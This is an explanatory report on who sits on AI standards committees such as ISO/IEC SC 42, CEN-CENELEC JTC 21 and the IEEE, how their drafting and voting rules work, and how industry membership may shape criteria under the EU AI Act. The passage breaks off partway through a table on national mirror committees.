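# Who writes AI technical standards: representation in standards committees and government AI institutes, and its effect on the criteria they adopt

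## What are AI technical standards, and why does it matter who writes them?

A technical standard is a document, agreed by a recognised body, that sets requirements, recommendations, definitions or test methods for a product or process. Standards specify the dimensions of shipping containers and the strength of bicycle helmets, for example. Committees now also write standards for artificial intelligence, covering how a company should manage an AI system's risks, what the system's logs must contain, and how to measure whether it treats groups of people differently. Volunteers draft these standards, and most of them have employers who pay for their time.

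Standards are voluntary by default, but some AI standards carry legal or commercial weight, especially in the European Union, where the AI Act of 2024 leaves much of its technical detail to standards. This is why people care who sits on the committees that write them, and whether membership changes the criteria they adopt. A criterion here means a specific test, threshold, definition or requirement used to judge an AI system or its maker.

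### An example: bias in hiring software

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview places software for sorting CVs in the high-risk class. Europe's AI standards committee is drafting a standard on bias, prEN 18283 (the "pr" marks a draft). The text is confidential, but according to a summary in the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), it will define concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias. In practice, a developer of CV-sorting software who works to a standard of this kind names the groups to compare, picks a measure, runs the software on test data, decides whether the gap between groups is too wide, corrects it if so, and keeps a record.

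Whether hiring software meets a fairness standard can depend on which measure of fairness the standard uses. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and the software shortlists 150 of the men (15%) and 120 of the women (12%). Women do worse by shortlisting rate. Now suppose that 200 of the men and 150 of the women were qualified, and that the software shortlisted 120 of those men and 90 of those women. That is 60% of the qualified applicants in each group, so by this measure there is no gap. Statisticians use both measures. The software would fail a standard that required equal shortlisting rates, but it would pass one that required equal rates among qualified applicants, and probably one that let the developer choose the measure. Someone also has to decide who counts as "qualified", and if that decision is based on the employer's past hiring, it will carry over any prejudice in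 that hiring.

The main types of content in a standard are requirements, recommendations and test methods. Drafters mark requirements with "shall" and recommendations with "should", and a product can conform to a standard without meeting any of its recommendations. A test method describes how to measure something, but doesn't necessarily set the result needed to pass. The draft prEN 18281, for instance, covers how to select, carry out and interpret evaluations of computer-vision systems.

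A standard's definitions determine what the rest of it applies to, and so can determine whose complaints count. For example, the summary of the bias standard includes bias that is unwanted by the provider (the company that develops the system) and the deployer (the organisation that uses it), according to their own specification. The job applicant is neither, though the summary is only one paragraph long and "includes" leaves room for other kinds of bias.

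Some documents contain no requirements. DIN's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, a project page from the German national standards body, describes a planned guide to the other European texts as purely informative, with no legal effect.

### The bodies

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have national bodies as members, such as BSI for the United Kingdom and AFNOR for France. Their joint committee on AI is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42). According to ISO, the committee dates from 2017, the American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat, and Wael Diab is chair until the end of 2027. Outside organisations, including Consumers International, the OECD, the European Commission and the IEEE, can follow its work as liaisons. Its best-known publication is probably ISO/IEC 42001,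 a standard for how an organisation manages its AI work.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a US-based professional association that also publishes standards. People join its working groups as individuals or on behalf of companies and other organisations, rather than through national delegations. Its 7000 series deals with ethical questions in system design, and IEEE 7003 covers algorithmic bias, so a developer of CV software might have to choose between an IEEE standard and a European one on the same subject.

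CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC. They too are private organisations with national bodies as members. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, has its secretariat at Danish Standards. CEN-CENELEC tasks it with adopting international standards, including those of SC 42, where they suit Europe, and writing European ones where they do not. For example, ISO/IEC 42001 does not cover everything the AI Act requires of a provider's quality management system, as ETUC's newsletter explains, so JTC 21 wrote a separate standard, EN 18286.

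Government AI institutes are newer than standards committees. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, and the UK AI Security Institute evaluate AI models and develop ways of testing them. They publish tests, findings and guidance, but usually not formal standards, and each institute decides what to publish without a vote of national bodies. Government guidance can still acquire legal weight. Texas's 2025 AI law made substantial compliance with a NIST risk framework part of a defence that companies can raise.

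### How a voluntary text gains force

In the EU, standards gain legal weight mainly through the presumption of conformity. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for a standard to support a particular law. A committee drafts it and attaches an "Annex Z", a table that matches its clauses to the articles of the law. If the Commission finds the result adequate, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The text is then a harmonised standard, and authorities must presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers. A company may take another route, but it must then show, without an agreed benchmark, that its solution satisfies the law.

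Certain EU product laws let a manufacturer skip an outside assessor if it has applied harmonised standards. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI keeps that option only if it has applied harmonised standards, or common specifications (technical rules that the European Commission adopts itself), that cover all the Act's requirements for the system. A manufacturer that ignores the standards may therefore have to pay for an external assessment.

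In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that it could interpret a harmonised standard written by a private body, because such a standard forms part of EU law once its reference is published in the Official Journal. A builder had used crushed stone from Irish Asphalt under a youth centre in Dublin, and pyrite in the stone swelled and cracked the floors. The dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for such material. The Court reasoned that the Commission had requested the standard and supervised its drafting, and that its legal effects came from the directive behind it, though the standard itself remained voluntary.

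When private committees write part of the law and publishers sell it, that is hard to reconcile with the idea that citizens can read the law and know who made it. In 2024 the same Court found an overriding public interest in releasing a set of harmonised toy-safety standards. The process for writing AI standards has drawn similar complaints. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, objected that CEN-CENELEC published neither minutes nor a list of participants. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) pointed to the transparency principle in the bodies' code of conduct. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), dated 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho pressed the Commission for more openness in how these standards are developed.

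Outside the EU's system, the pressure to follow standards is mostly commercial. A hospital or ministry that buys AI can write a standard into the tender, and suppliers who want the contract will comply. Auditors sell certification against ISO/IEC 42001, and once a few large customers ask for the certificate, it becomes hard to do without. Governments also face pressure from trade law. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, members should base their technical regulations on relevant international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. A standard from SC 42 can therefore shape the rules of a country that sent nobody to the meetings.

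### Where the AI Act standards stand

The Commission made its first request in May 2023, before the Act had passed, and CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline. An amended request followed in mid-2025. The committee's slides for member states, in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), give the new deadline as August 2026. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, gives August 2025, which would have left about two months. To save time, the two bodies decided to let drafts that did well in public consultation skip the final vote. Comments from that consultation would wait for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), which called the measure exceptional and temporary.

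So far this has produced one harmonised standard, EN 18286. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over an AI system's life cycle, chiefly under Article 17 of the Act. It concerns how a provider organises its work. The more contested criteria belong to other texts, all of which were still in development on 21 October, according to European Parliament Research. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists drafts on subjects including risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity and bias. It also lists a published standard on the competence of AI ethicists, which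 carries no presumption of conformity.

By October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. It relies instead on a code of practice, and following the code does not create a presumption of conformity.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation dated 8 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules. The reasons given in its preamble include late standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities.

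| | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| CEN and CENELEC deliver the standards | April 2025 | August 2026 (missed for most) |
| Rules apply to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring (Annex III of the Act) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules apply to high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

In November 2025 the Commission had proposed that the rules start applying once standards and other support tools were ready, with the same two dates as the latest possible start. Parliament and Council kept only the fixed dates, so a further delay in the committee would no longer automatically postpone the rules. They also required the Commission to request new standards for companies that must comply with both the AI Act and a product law.

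### What the Act leaves open

Who writes the standards matters because, on several points, the Act leaves the committees much more than engineering details to decide. Under Article 9, a provider must reduce the risks of a high-risk system until the residual risk, meaning what remains after all the safeguards, "is judged to be acceptable". The article sets no numerical limit and does not specify who makes that judgment. A standard could set a limit, require the provider to consult the people affected, or let the provider choose its own limit and record its reasons. Any of these would be workable, but they differ in who makes the final decision about what risk is acceptable.

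Article 10 requires data sets to be "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose. For CV software, that could mean representative of past applicants or of everyone who could do the job. Data that accurately represent an engineering firm's past applicants may include very few women, and would then poorly represent the second group. JTC 21's draft on data sets will define metrics and a method for assessing representativeness, so the committee will also make this choice unless it leaves that to others. The 2026 amendments did not change either phrase.

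*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about robustness, which is roughly a system's ability to keep performing when conditions change. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of robustness but supplies no metrics or thresholds. The paper's examples show that the right test depends on which errors matter most. A shop owner who uses a system to detect shoplifters may accept false alarms as long as the system catches most thieves, and might well write the test that way. A customer wrongly stopped by a guard would probably want a limit on false alarms.

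The committee's discretion is limited. Commission staff assess drafts before the Commission cites them, and many clauses, such as those on the format of a log entry, would be much the same whoever wrote them. Tamponi and colleagues worry more about standards so general that they settle little and leave each provider to interpret them. Such standards would reduce the committee's influence but leave the decision to the provider, which has the most direct stake in it. Committee members may also have discretion without using it to benefit their employers. An attendance list can show who had the opportunity to influence a standard, but showing that they did requires tracing a change in the text back to the people who wanted it.

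### Three meanings of "representation"

People who call a committee unrepresentative can mean different things. Some mean that consumers, workers and small firms lack a voice alongside large technology companies. The EU funds four organisations to represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment. They are called "Annex III organisations" after an annex to the EU's standardisation regulation, not Annex III of the AI Act.

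Representation can also refer to countries, as it does in ISO, IEC, CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national bodies. The third meaning refers to knowledge, gained either through training or through being affected by an AI system's decisions. It concerns whether a committee includes someone who understands machine learning, someone who knows discrimination law, and someone whose application a machine has rejected.

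One person can count towards the representation of countries, expertise and interests at once. For example, a statistician at the Dublin office of an American software company who joined through the Irish national body would add a country and some expertise, but the interest she added would be that of another large firm. Counts can also miss non-profits. At JTC 21's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, ETUC and the consumer organisation ANEC came under their own names, but people from SaferAI, a non-profit, sat in national delegations, so a count of delegations would have missed them.

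The three can also conflict. Commission officials told the Copenhagen meeting that the delays came largely from a shortage of technical expertise. Two months earlier, the committee had reported in its slides a large influx of experts who were new to drafting standards. AFNOR has since been preparing EU-funded training material for them.

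## How does a working group turn its members' views into a standard?

Individual experts write an ISO/IEC standard, and countries vote on it. Because the rules for the two steps differ, a company can have considerable influence over the wording but very little over the vote.

The rules are in the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1, and ISO (2026) told its committees to apply a new edition from 5 October 2026. Under this edition (ISO/IEC, 2026), each country has one vote in a joint committee such as SC 42. A national body can join as a participating member, which must vote, or as an observing member, which may comment and attend meetings.

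### One draft, from proposal to publication

Suppose that a company in Dublin sells CV-sorting software and wants an international standard on how to test it.

| Stage | Who may speak | Who writes | Who votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | National bodies and a few others | The proposer | Participating countries |
| Working draft | Experts registered in the working group | The project leader or editor, with the group | Nobody |
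| Committee draft | The committee's member countries and liaison organisations | The working group, answering comments | Nobody, unless consensus is in doubt |
| Enquiry draft | All national bodies, and liaison organisations | The working group, answering comments | All national bodies |
| Final draft | All national bodies, but their comments wait for the next edition | Nobody, apart from correcting obvious slips | All national bodies |

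The company cannot propose the standard itself, so it has to persuade someone who can, most obviously the Irish national body. The proposer nominates a project leader and should supply a first working draft, or at least an outline. Participating countries then have 12 weeks to vote, or eight if the chair shortens the ballot. The project goes ahead if two-thirds of those voting approve and, in a committee as large as SC 42, at least five of the approving countries nominate experts to work on it.

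The first draft is a good place to influence a standard, because everyone afterwards reacts to its wording. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, says in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* that drafting often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions. Companies that already have an internal policy can submit it and use it to frame the standard. The closer the final standard is to that policy, the less the company has to change. This is only an opportunity, though, since the group can reject most of what it receives.

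An approved project goes to a working group. Participating countries appoint experts, who act in a personal capacity and do not have to defend their country's position, although their employers still pay their salaries. Non-profit organisations with liaison status can also send people, some of whom may lead projects, but the organisations cannot vote on the draft. The committee may limit how many experts each country sends. People who have not registered can attend only as guests, for up to two meetings. A country that appoints no experts has no say in the wording until the group has finished its draft.

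The convenor chairs the group. The committee appoints convenors for terms of up to three years, with no limit on reappointment. According to ISO, the committee needs no ballot if only one person stands. Convenors must set aside their national positions. They decide how long to spend on a dispute and which guests to invite. Since the group works by consensus, they also judge when it has agreed.

The editor is responsible for the text of the draft. Under the new rules, the committee doesn't have to appoint an editor, and if it doesn't, the project leader does the job. Editors must follow the group's instructions, but these can leave some of the wording up to them. If members roughly agree that developers ought to justify their choice of fairness measure, the editor may have to choose between a requirement ("shall") and a recommendation ("should"). Other members can object to the wording if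 they notice it. Some editors work for companies with a stake in the subject. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Overview of LITD 30*, from around late 2024, lists an employee of Intel India as the editor of a document on verifying AI systems.

When the group has finished, the committee's members get at least eight weeks to comment on the result, now called a committee draft. This is the main opportunity for countries to change the technical content. The committee must respond to every comment, but it can reject any of them. The working group usually sorts through the comments, so the people who wrote a clause often decide whether a criticism of it is right. This makes some sense because they know why the clause is there, but it favours whoever can attend the meetings. If two participating countries dislike the plan for how to proceed, they can force a discussion.

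The chair can also skip the committee draft after the working group confirms its agreement. Under the rules, the chair should not do this if it could compromise consensus or quality. If the draft is skipped, countries get their first chance to comment when the text is already out for a vote.

### What counts as consensus

The Directives define consensus as general agreement, without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". The process must also include an effort to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote*, a guide for European voters, uses the same definition and distinguishes consensus from unanimity, where nobody votes against.

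The committee's leadership decides case by case what the "concerned interests" are and whether an objection comes from an important part of them. If it does not, the leadership records the objection and carries on. If it does, the leadership must try in good faith to resolve the dispute. The objectors can appeal, but they have no veto.

An objection counts as sustained opposition only if someone has expressed it at a minuted meeting and maintained it. A consumer group that sends written comments but cannot attend would therefore find it hard to delay a draft through sustained opposition. If the chair is unsure whether a revised committee draft has consensus, approval by two-thirds of the participating countries that vote may be enough.

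### The two ISO/IEC votes

The enquiry draft goes to every national body for 12 weeks, including those that never joined the committee. It has to pass two tests:

- at least two-thirds of the votes cast by participating countries are in favour;
- no more than one-quarter of all votes cast are against.

If only participating countries vote, the second test is the stricter one. If 30 of them vote, 21 in favour and nine against, the draft passes the first test with 70% but fails the second because 30% of the votes are negative. If ten other countries also vote, all in favour, nine votes in 40 are negative (22.5%) and the draft passes. Countries that took no part in the drafting can therefore secure approval for a text that a sizeable minority of participants opposed.

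Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count. A country may not vote yes on condition that the text changes. If it badly wants a change, its best option is to vote no and explain why, since the committee must make every attempt to resolve negative votes.

The working group then goes through the comments again. A draft that has passed and needs no technical changes can go straight to publication. If the group makes technical changes, countries vote again, usually on a final draft. This vote lasts six weeks and uses the same thresholds. Nobody can change the technical content at this point.

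A project that has not reached the final vote within 36 months is cancelled automatically, unless it gets an extension of up to 12 months. The deadline puts pressure on everyone to compromise, though less on a company that would be happy with no standard.

### The European route

Drafting works in much the same way at CEN and CENELEC. CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026) allow each country one joint delegation in a committee such as JTC 21, normally with no more than three people at a meeting. The delegation should convey a national view that takes account of all the interests affected. Experts in the working groups again act in a personal capacity, and observer organisations can appoint experts too. Convenors serve for up to six years, with possible extensions. The committee's chair judges whether there is consensus, and if this is in doubt, a majority of the member countries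 can decide.

A 12-week enquiry follows, combining public comment with a vote. The final text then goes to an eight-week formal vote. If the enquiry vote was positive and the committee accepted no technical changes, it may skip the formal vote. If the standard passes, national bodies must adopt it as their own and withdraw any national standards that conflict with it.

Working group 2 of JTC 21 drafted EN 18286, the quality-management standard for the AI Act, and the enquiry began on 30 October 2025, according to CEN's *prEN 18286* (2025). Despite CEN-CENELEC's new shortcut for AI drafts, the standard apparently still went through the formal vote, which the catalogue entry for CEN's *EN 18286* (2026) lists as closing on 11 June 2026.

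The European votes give more weight to larger countries. CEN and CENELEC have different voting thresholds, and a joint committee uses those of whichever organisation leads the project. The draft, CEN's *prEN 18286* (2025), is addressed to CEN's members on its cover, so CEN's thresholds probably applied.

| | Share of countries voting in favour | Weighted share in favour |
|---|---|---|
| CEN | At least 55% | At least 65% of the population of the countries voting |
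| CENELEC | More than half | At least 71% of the weighted votes |

Germany has about 145 times Malta's weight in CEN's population count. CENELEC's weights vary much less, from three points for Malta and Iceland to 29 for the largest countries. ISO and IEC give Germany and Malta one vote each.

### The 2022 amendment

CEN and CENELEC have 34 member countries, five of which are outside the European Economic Area: the United Kingdom, Türkiye, Switzerland, Serbia and North Macedonia. Together they have 27% of the member countries' population, by CEN's count. Until a few years ago, they voted on the same terms as the other members on standards that the European Commission had requested.

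Since Regulation (EU) 2022/2480, only delegates of the national standards bodies can decide whether to accept a Commission request for standards, whether to start the projects needed to fulfil it, and whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standards. The change mattered most at ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, where companies are members in their own right and sit in the bodies that took some of these decisions. The Commission left ETSI out of its AI request because, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, it thought US and Chinese companies had gained the upper hand there.

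National bodies already voted at CEN and CENELEC, so the main effect there was to add a second count of the votes. Under CEN's *Voting policy*, officials count the votes of all members, and separately those of the 29 members in the European Economic Area. If the 29 approve a standard, it passes, whatever the overall result. If the 29 reject it but the full membership approves it, the committee discusses the result and advises the technical board above it. If the board cannot agree, its members from the 29 countries decide by weighted vote.

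None of this restricts who can draft the standard. An employee of an American or Chinese company can still join a JTC 21 working group if a national body appoints her, and she can then submit text, argue for it and help answer the comments.

### The IEEE's system

Each IEEE project is either an individual project or an entity project. In an individual project, people take part and vote as individuals, but they must declare their affiliations. In an entity project, the members are organisations such as companies, universities and agencies, and each has one vote however many people it sends.

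When the draft is ready, a separate balloting group votes on it. Its members respond to an open invitation and need not have worked on the draft. Under the IEEE's long-standing rules, at least 75% of the group must return a ballot, and at least 75% of those voting yes or no must approve. People who vote no can attach comments, which the drafters must answer. Substantive changes go back to the balloting group for another vote.

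Unlike ISO and CEN, the IEEE also has a numerical rule on the balance of interests. Each member of the balloting group declares an interest category, such as producer, user, academic or government, and traditionally no category may exceed a third of the group. Organisers check this when they form the balloting group, after most of the drafting. The IEEE also forbids any organisation or interest from dominating the working group, but it sets no quota there. A working group made up mostly of producers can therefore write the text that a more balanced group votes on.

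The balloting group can insist on changes, so the check is useful. But it comes late, when people are choosing between accepting a finished draft and delaying it further. It also relies on how people describe themselves, so a consultant whose main client is a software company may not count as a producer.

### Mirror committees and the cost of taking part

Before a country votes at ISO, IEC, CEN or CENELEC, its mirror committee (LITD 30 in India's case, for SC 42) has to agree on the national position. ISO/IEC make national bodies responsible for taking account of all relevant interests at home. Each national body largely decides how to do this. ISO/IEC encourage national bodies to abstain if they have no national consensus or lack expert input.

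A mirror committee can be an easier place to win an argument than an international meeting, because it is closer to home and fewer people in the room may know the subject. If only one member has read a 60-page draft, the country may well submit her comments as its own. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company with branches in several EU countries can join the national body in each by paying the membership fee, and can then ask to be part of the delegation. Some of the Observatory's sources suggested that large companies also pay consultants to speak for them in countries where they have no office.

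Fees differ between national bodies, and they are only part of the cost. People may also need to buy documents. DIN (2026), for example, listed the German edition of the draft quality-management standard from €149.80 while it was open for public comment. Travel adds more, although the ISO/IEC rules now call for remote access to meetings as far as possible. Translation can add to the cost too, because CEN and CENELEC normally expect a national comment in French or German to come with an English translation.

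The greatest burden of taking part is probably time. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Business Plan for JTC 21* (2022), a European standard takes about three to five years. Someone who works on it one day a week for three years will spend roughly 140 working days on it. A large company can make this part of an employee's job, but a charity with four staff has to give up a good deal of other work.

Lists of registered experts tend to overstate how many people are working on a document. Five Indian experts offered to help add generative AI to SC 42's terminology standard, but the Bureau of Indian Standards listed only one of them as contributing. For a guidance document on human oversight, it listed four volunteers and no contributors. Some volunteers may have lost interest or found that others were already doing the work, but a shortage of time seems a likely reason for many.

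### A hypothetical firm in seven countries

An anonymous expert described to Corporate Europe Observatory a meeting at which people from seven countries voiced very similar opinions. They all had the same line manager, but their agreement looked like consensus until the expert realised this. Dornier recalled a smaller case, in which one company's expert defended a comment from a colleague in another country's delegation.

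To see what seven people can do under the real thresholds, suppose a firm has one employee in each of seven national mirror committees, each with 20 members. All seven also sit in the 25-member international working group. The firm opposes a draft, and everyone it cannot influence supports it. For the CEN votes, assume that all 34 countries take part and that the Commission requested the standard.

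| Setting | The firm's weight | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Working group | 7 of 25 voices (28%) | The convenor has to judge whether there is consensus |
| Each mirror committee | 1 of 20 voices (5%) | The firm has to persuade the others, in seven countries |
| ISO/IEC vote with 30 participating countries | No vote of its own; 7 of 30 (23%) if it wins over all seven countries | The draft passes |
| CEN vote, with the firm in Ireland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Luxembourg, Denmark, Sweden and Finland | No vote of its own; if it wins over all seven, 13% of the population in the EEA count | The draft passes |
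| CEN vote, with the firm in Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Poland, Romania and the Netherlands | No vote of its own; if it wins over all seven, 73% of the population in the EEA count | The draft fails |
| IEEE individual ballot with 100 voters | 7 votes (7%) | The draft passes |
| IEEE entity ballot | 1 vote | The draft passes, unless the group is tiny |

The firm supplies more than a quarter of the working group's members without having to persuade anyone. It has no votes in the national ballot, however, unless it persuades countries' mirror committees, and even persuading all seven may not be enough to block the draft. The ISO/IEC result is close, since seven negative votes would exceed one-quarter of the total and block the draft if only 27 countries voted.

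At CEN, which countries oppose a standard matters more than how many do. Germany, France and Austria together have just over 35% of the population in the EEA count, so these three could stop a requested standard from passing that count, while the seven smaller countries could not. The standard could still be adopted, because the overall count would be positive and the matter would go to the committee and then the technical board.

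The firm would also find it easier to start a project than to block one. Five countries must commit experts to a new ISO/IEC project, fewer than the firm's seven, but two-thirds of the participating countries that vote would still have to approve it.

How much the seven people's views count in the working group depends largely on the convenor. Consensus is defined by interests, not the number of people, so a convenor who knows that the seven share an employer has good reason to treat them as one interest. But a convenor may not know who employs them. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that speakers at JTC 21 meetings are introduced only by name and country.

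## Who sits on the European committee for AI standards?

Company employees are probably the largest group on JTC 21, the European committee for AI standards. Whether industry has a majority is less clear and depends a good deal on whether consultants count as industry.

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of members, as CEPS (2023), a Brussels think tank, pointed out before most of the drafting had begun. The European Commission, replying to an inquiry that the European Ombudsman opened in September 2025, explained that the committee's internal list gives each expert's national body but not their employer. If AFNOR appoints someone from IBM, for example, the list shows only the link to AFNOR. To find out whom the members work for, a campaign group and an academic have looked them up one by one, and the committee has asked them, but the results seem to conflict.

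### Looking the members up

Corporate Europe Observatory published the best-known count in January 2025. Its researchers searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21". They added people whom other users' posts clearly described as members, and a few more from sources such as conference speaker profiles, for a total of 143 people.

| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
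| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

The Observatory's headline figure of 55% combines companies and consultancies. Companies alone fall well short of half, so industry has a majority only if consultants are counted with it. There is good reason to count them that way, since Deloitte and Ernst & Young each had several people on the committee and both sell services to large companies. But a consultant can also work for a ministry, or mostly for herself, and other members may not know which. Two experts interviewed by the researcher Mélanie Gornet said that companies, especially Chinese ones, hire consultants to represent them, and that colleagues then see only the consulting firm's name.

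More than half of the 54 company representatives worked for European firms, most of which had only one person on the committee. Nearly a quarter worked for American firms. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four people each, Amazon had two and Google at least one, so together they had at least 15 of the 54. The Observatory also found 11 people who used to work for Microsoft, IBM, Google or Huawei. In a count by current employer, a long-time IBM engineer who has just moved to a university would be an academic. She may well keep her old views, though she is no longer paid to defend them.

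The Observatory acknowledged that it could not confirm every membership and that some members do not mention the committee online, but it saw no reason to expect a bias in who does. That seems optimistic, since a consultant who sells advice on standards has a much stronger reason to advertise membership than a civil servant does. One of Gornet's interviewees, who runs a small company, tells potential clients that the company is writing the standards they will have to follow. Another complained of people who promote their standards work on social media without ever having taken an active part. But an employee who joins only to keep her company informed may not mention her membership, so the bias could go in either direction.

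Press coverage omitted some of this caution. For example, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025) described the 143 as the members taking part in the committee, when they were only those the Observatory had found.

### The members nobody identified

In January 2025 the European Commission told the Observatory that the committee had more than 200 registered experts. If there were exactly 200, and all 143 people in the count were members, then 57 members are unidentified. The industry share would be 39% (78 of 200) if none of those 57 worked for a company or consultancy, and 67.5% (135 of 200) if all of them did.

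In a committee of N people, the share who worked for companies or consultancies is between 78/N and (N − 65)/N, because 78 of the people identified worked for them and 65 did not. This range gets wider as the committee gets larger.

| Size of committee | Unidentified members | Lowest industry share | Highest industry share | Unidentified members needed for an industry majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
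| 143 | 0 | 55% | 55% | None |
| 200 | 57 | 39% | 67.5% | 23 (40% of them) |
| 218 | 75 | 36% | 70% | 32 (43% of them) |
| 300 | 157 | 26% | 78% | 73 (46% of them) |

The 218 people Gornet found were registered in just one of the committee's five working groups, so the full committee may be considerably larger. If some of the 143 were not members, the range would be even wider.

The extremes are very unlikely, because all the unidentified members would have to be of one kind. As the last column shows, industry has a majority in a committee of 200 if at least 40% of the unidentified members work for companies or consultancies. Among the members the Observatory identified, 55% did. An industry majority, with consultants included, is therefore a reasonable guess, but it would be wrong if the members who are not on LinkedIn are mostly officials and academics.

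### Working from a registration list

For her doctoral thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, Gornet (2025) used a working group's registration list, a better starting point than LinkedIn. She got access to it by registering with AFNOR and joining working group 4, which covers foundational and societal aspects of AI and was drafting a broad standard on trustworthiness. She attended the group's meetings from June 2023 and looked up the main affiliation of all 218 people on the list. She also interviewed 16 experts from across the committee, most of them with a colleague. *A peek into European standards making for AI* (Gornet and Herman, 2024) first reported this fieldwork, so the two works are one body of evidence.

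Three out of four people on the list belonged to private bodies, and almost a third of the total worked for transnational companies. Gornet counted everyone outside government and academia as private, including people from consumer groups, trade unions and the standards bodies themselves, so her figure doesn't show that industry had a majority. Government and universities together supplied only about a quarter of the group.

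Because she began with a complete list, her figures do not depend on which members publicise their involvement. However, they cover only one working group, whose subject probably attracts more people from outside industry than cybersecurity does, for example. Many members also have more than one affiliation. Academics told her that universities rarely fund standards work, and some experts make up the difference by teaching, consulting or working for a private organisation. Her data classify people by their main job, so a professor who also consults is counted as either an academic or a consultant, not both.

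France had 49 people on the list, Germany 25, the United Kingdom 20 and Italy 13, so four national bodies had appointed almost half of the group. Another 12 people came from partner organisations, such as those for consumers and workers, which do not go through a national body. One interviewee thought the large British presence was normal, since the AI Act will affect British companies too. Another thought it weakened the EU's control over its own standards.

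Many members appointed by European bodies worked for companies with headquarters in the United States, Japan or China, so an expert's national body is often a poor guide to the employer's nationality. One JTC 21 expert told the Observatory of meetings where nobody else was European, or at least nobody else represented a European interest. The Observatory found too many European companies for this to be typical of the committee, but it may well be true of particular meetings.

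Some members join through personal recruitment. One of Gornet's interviewees had brought in about 15 people and was quite satisfied with the result. Another explained that like-minded recruits add weight in negotiations. Fifteen people are 7.5% of a 200-member committee, so one energetic recruiter could account for much of the difference between a minority and a majority.

### The committee's own survey

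Trade unions chair JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness. From 14 to 31 March 2025, the group surveyed members about their nationality, gender, skills, the interests they represent and the time they spend on the work, and it planned to compare the answers with attendance records from the committee's plenary meetings (ETUC, 2025). The committee circulated the results internally in August, and ETUC planned to publish a summary in the next issue of its newsletter on AI standards.

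The European Commission summarised the results for the Ombudsman by saying that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts in JTC 21. The Ombudsman had asked how many members represented each group, but the Commission gave no numbers, response rate or definition of "independents".

This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's acknowledgement in January that industry still supplied most participants. Only about two months separate the two dates, so a change in membership is unlikely to explain much of the difference. The Commission had no official figures in January, and in August it told the Observatory that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. Its January statement must therefore have been an impression, though its officials regularly attend the meetings.

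Non-response could explain it. Suppose 110 of 200 members work in industry, for companies or consultancies. If 30% of them and 50% of the other members answer the questionnaire, there will be 33 replies from industry and 45 from everyone else. Industry would then have 55% of the members but only 42% of the replies. People from unions, charities and universities might be keener to answer a survey about inclusiveness, although company employees who work on standards full-time may find it easier to make the time.

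How people are classified could produce the same reversal even if everyone replied. If the 24 consultants among the Observatory's 143 people were called "independents" and grouped with the academics, think tanks and civil society, that group would have 60 people, or 42%. If 12 of the 29 people in the "everyone else" row were public officials, adding them would bring the total to 72, just over half. The same people could therefore be reported as 55% industry or as more than 50% non-industry, without a mistake in either report.

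For most of working group 4 to count as "independent", at least 110 of its 218 members would have to qualify. About 55 came from government or academia, and the partner organisations supplied 12 more. The other 43 or so needed for a majority would have to come from other non-profits, think tanks, research institutes, freelancers and consultants. That is possible, but it requires a fairly broad definition of "independent".

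It's unlikely that anyone skewed the survey on purpose. The unions and consumer groups that lead the task group usually complain that they have too few seats, so a result showing industry in the minority does not help them. But without the response rate and the categories, the Commission's sentence is weaker evidence than Gornet's list, and it cannot support the claim that industry has lost its majority, if it had one.

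### The committees at home

Countries vote on European standards, so the membership of their national mirror committees also matters. A few national bodies publish this membership. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) gives the corporate share for three countries, and the rest of the table comes from the group's longer investigation.

| | Members listed | Corporate interests | Academics and researchers | Civil society |
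|---|---|---|---|---|
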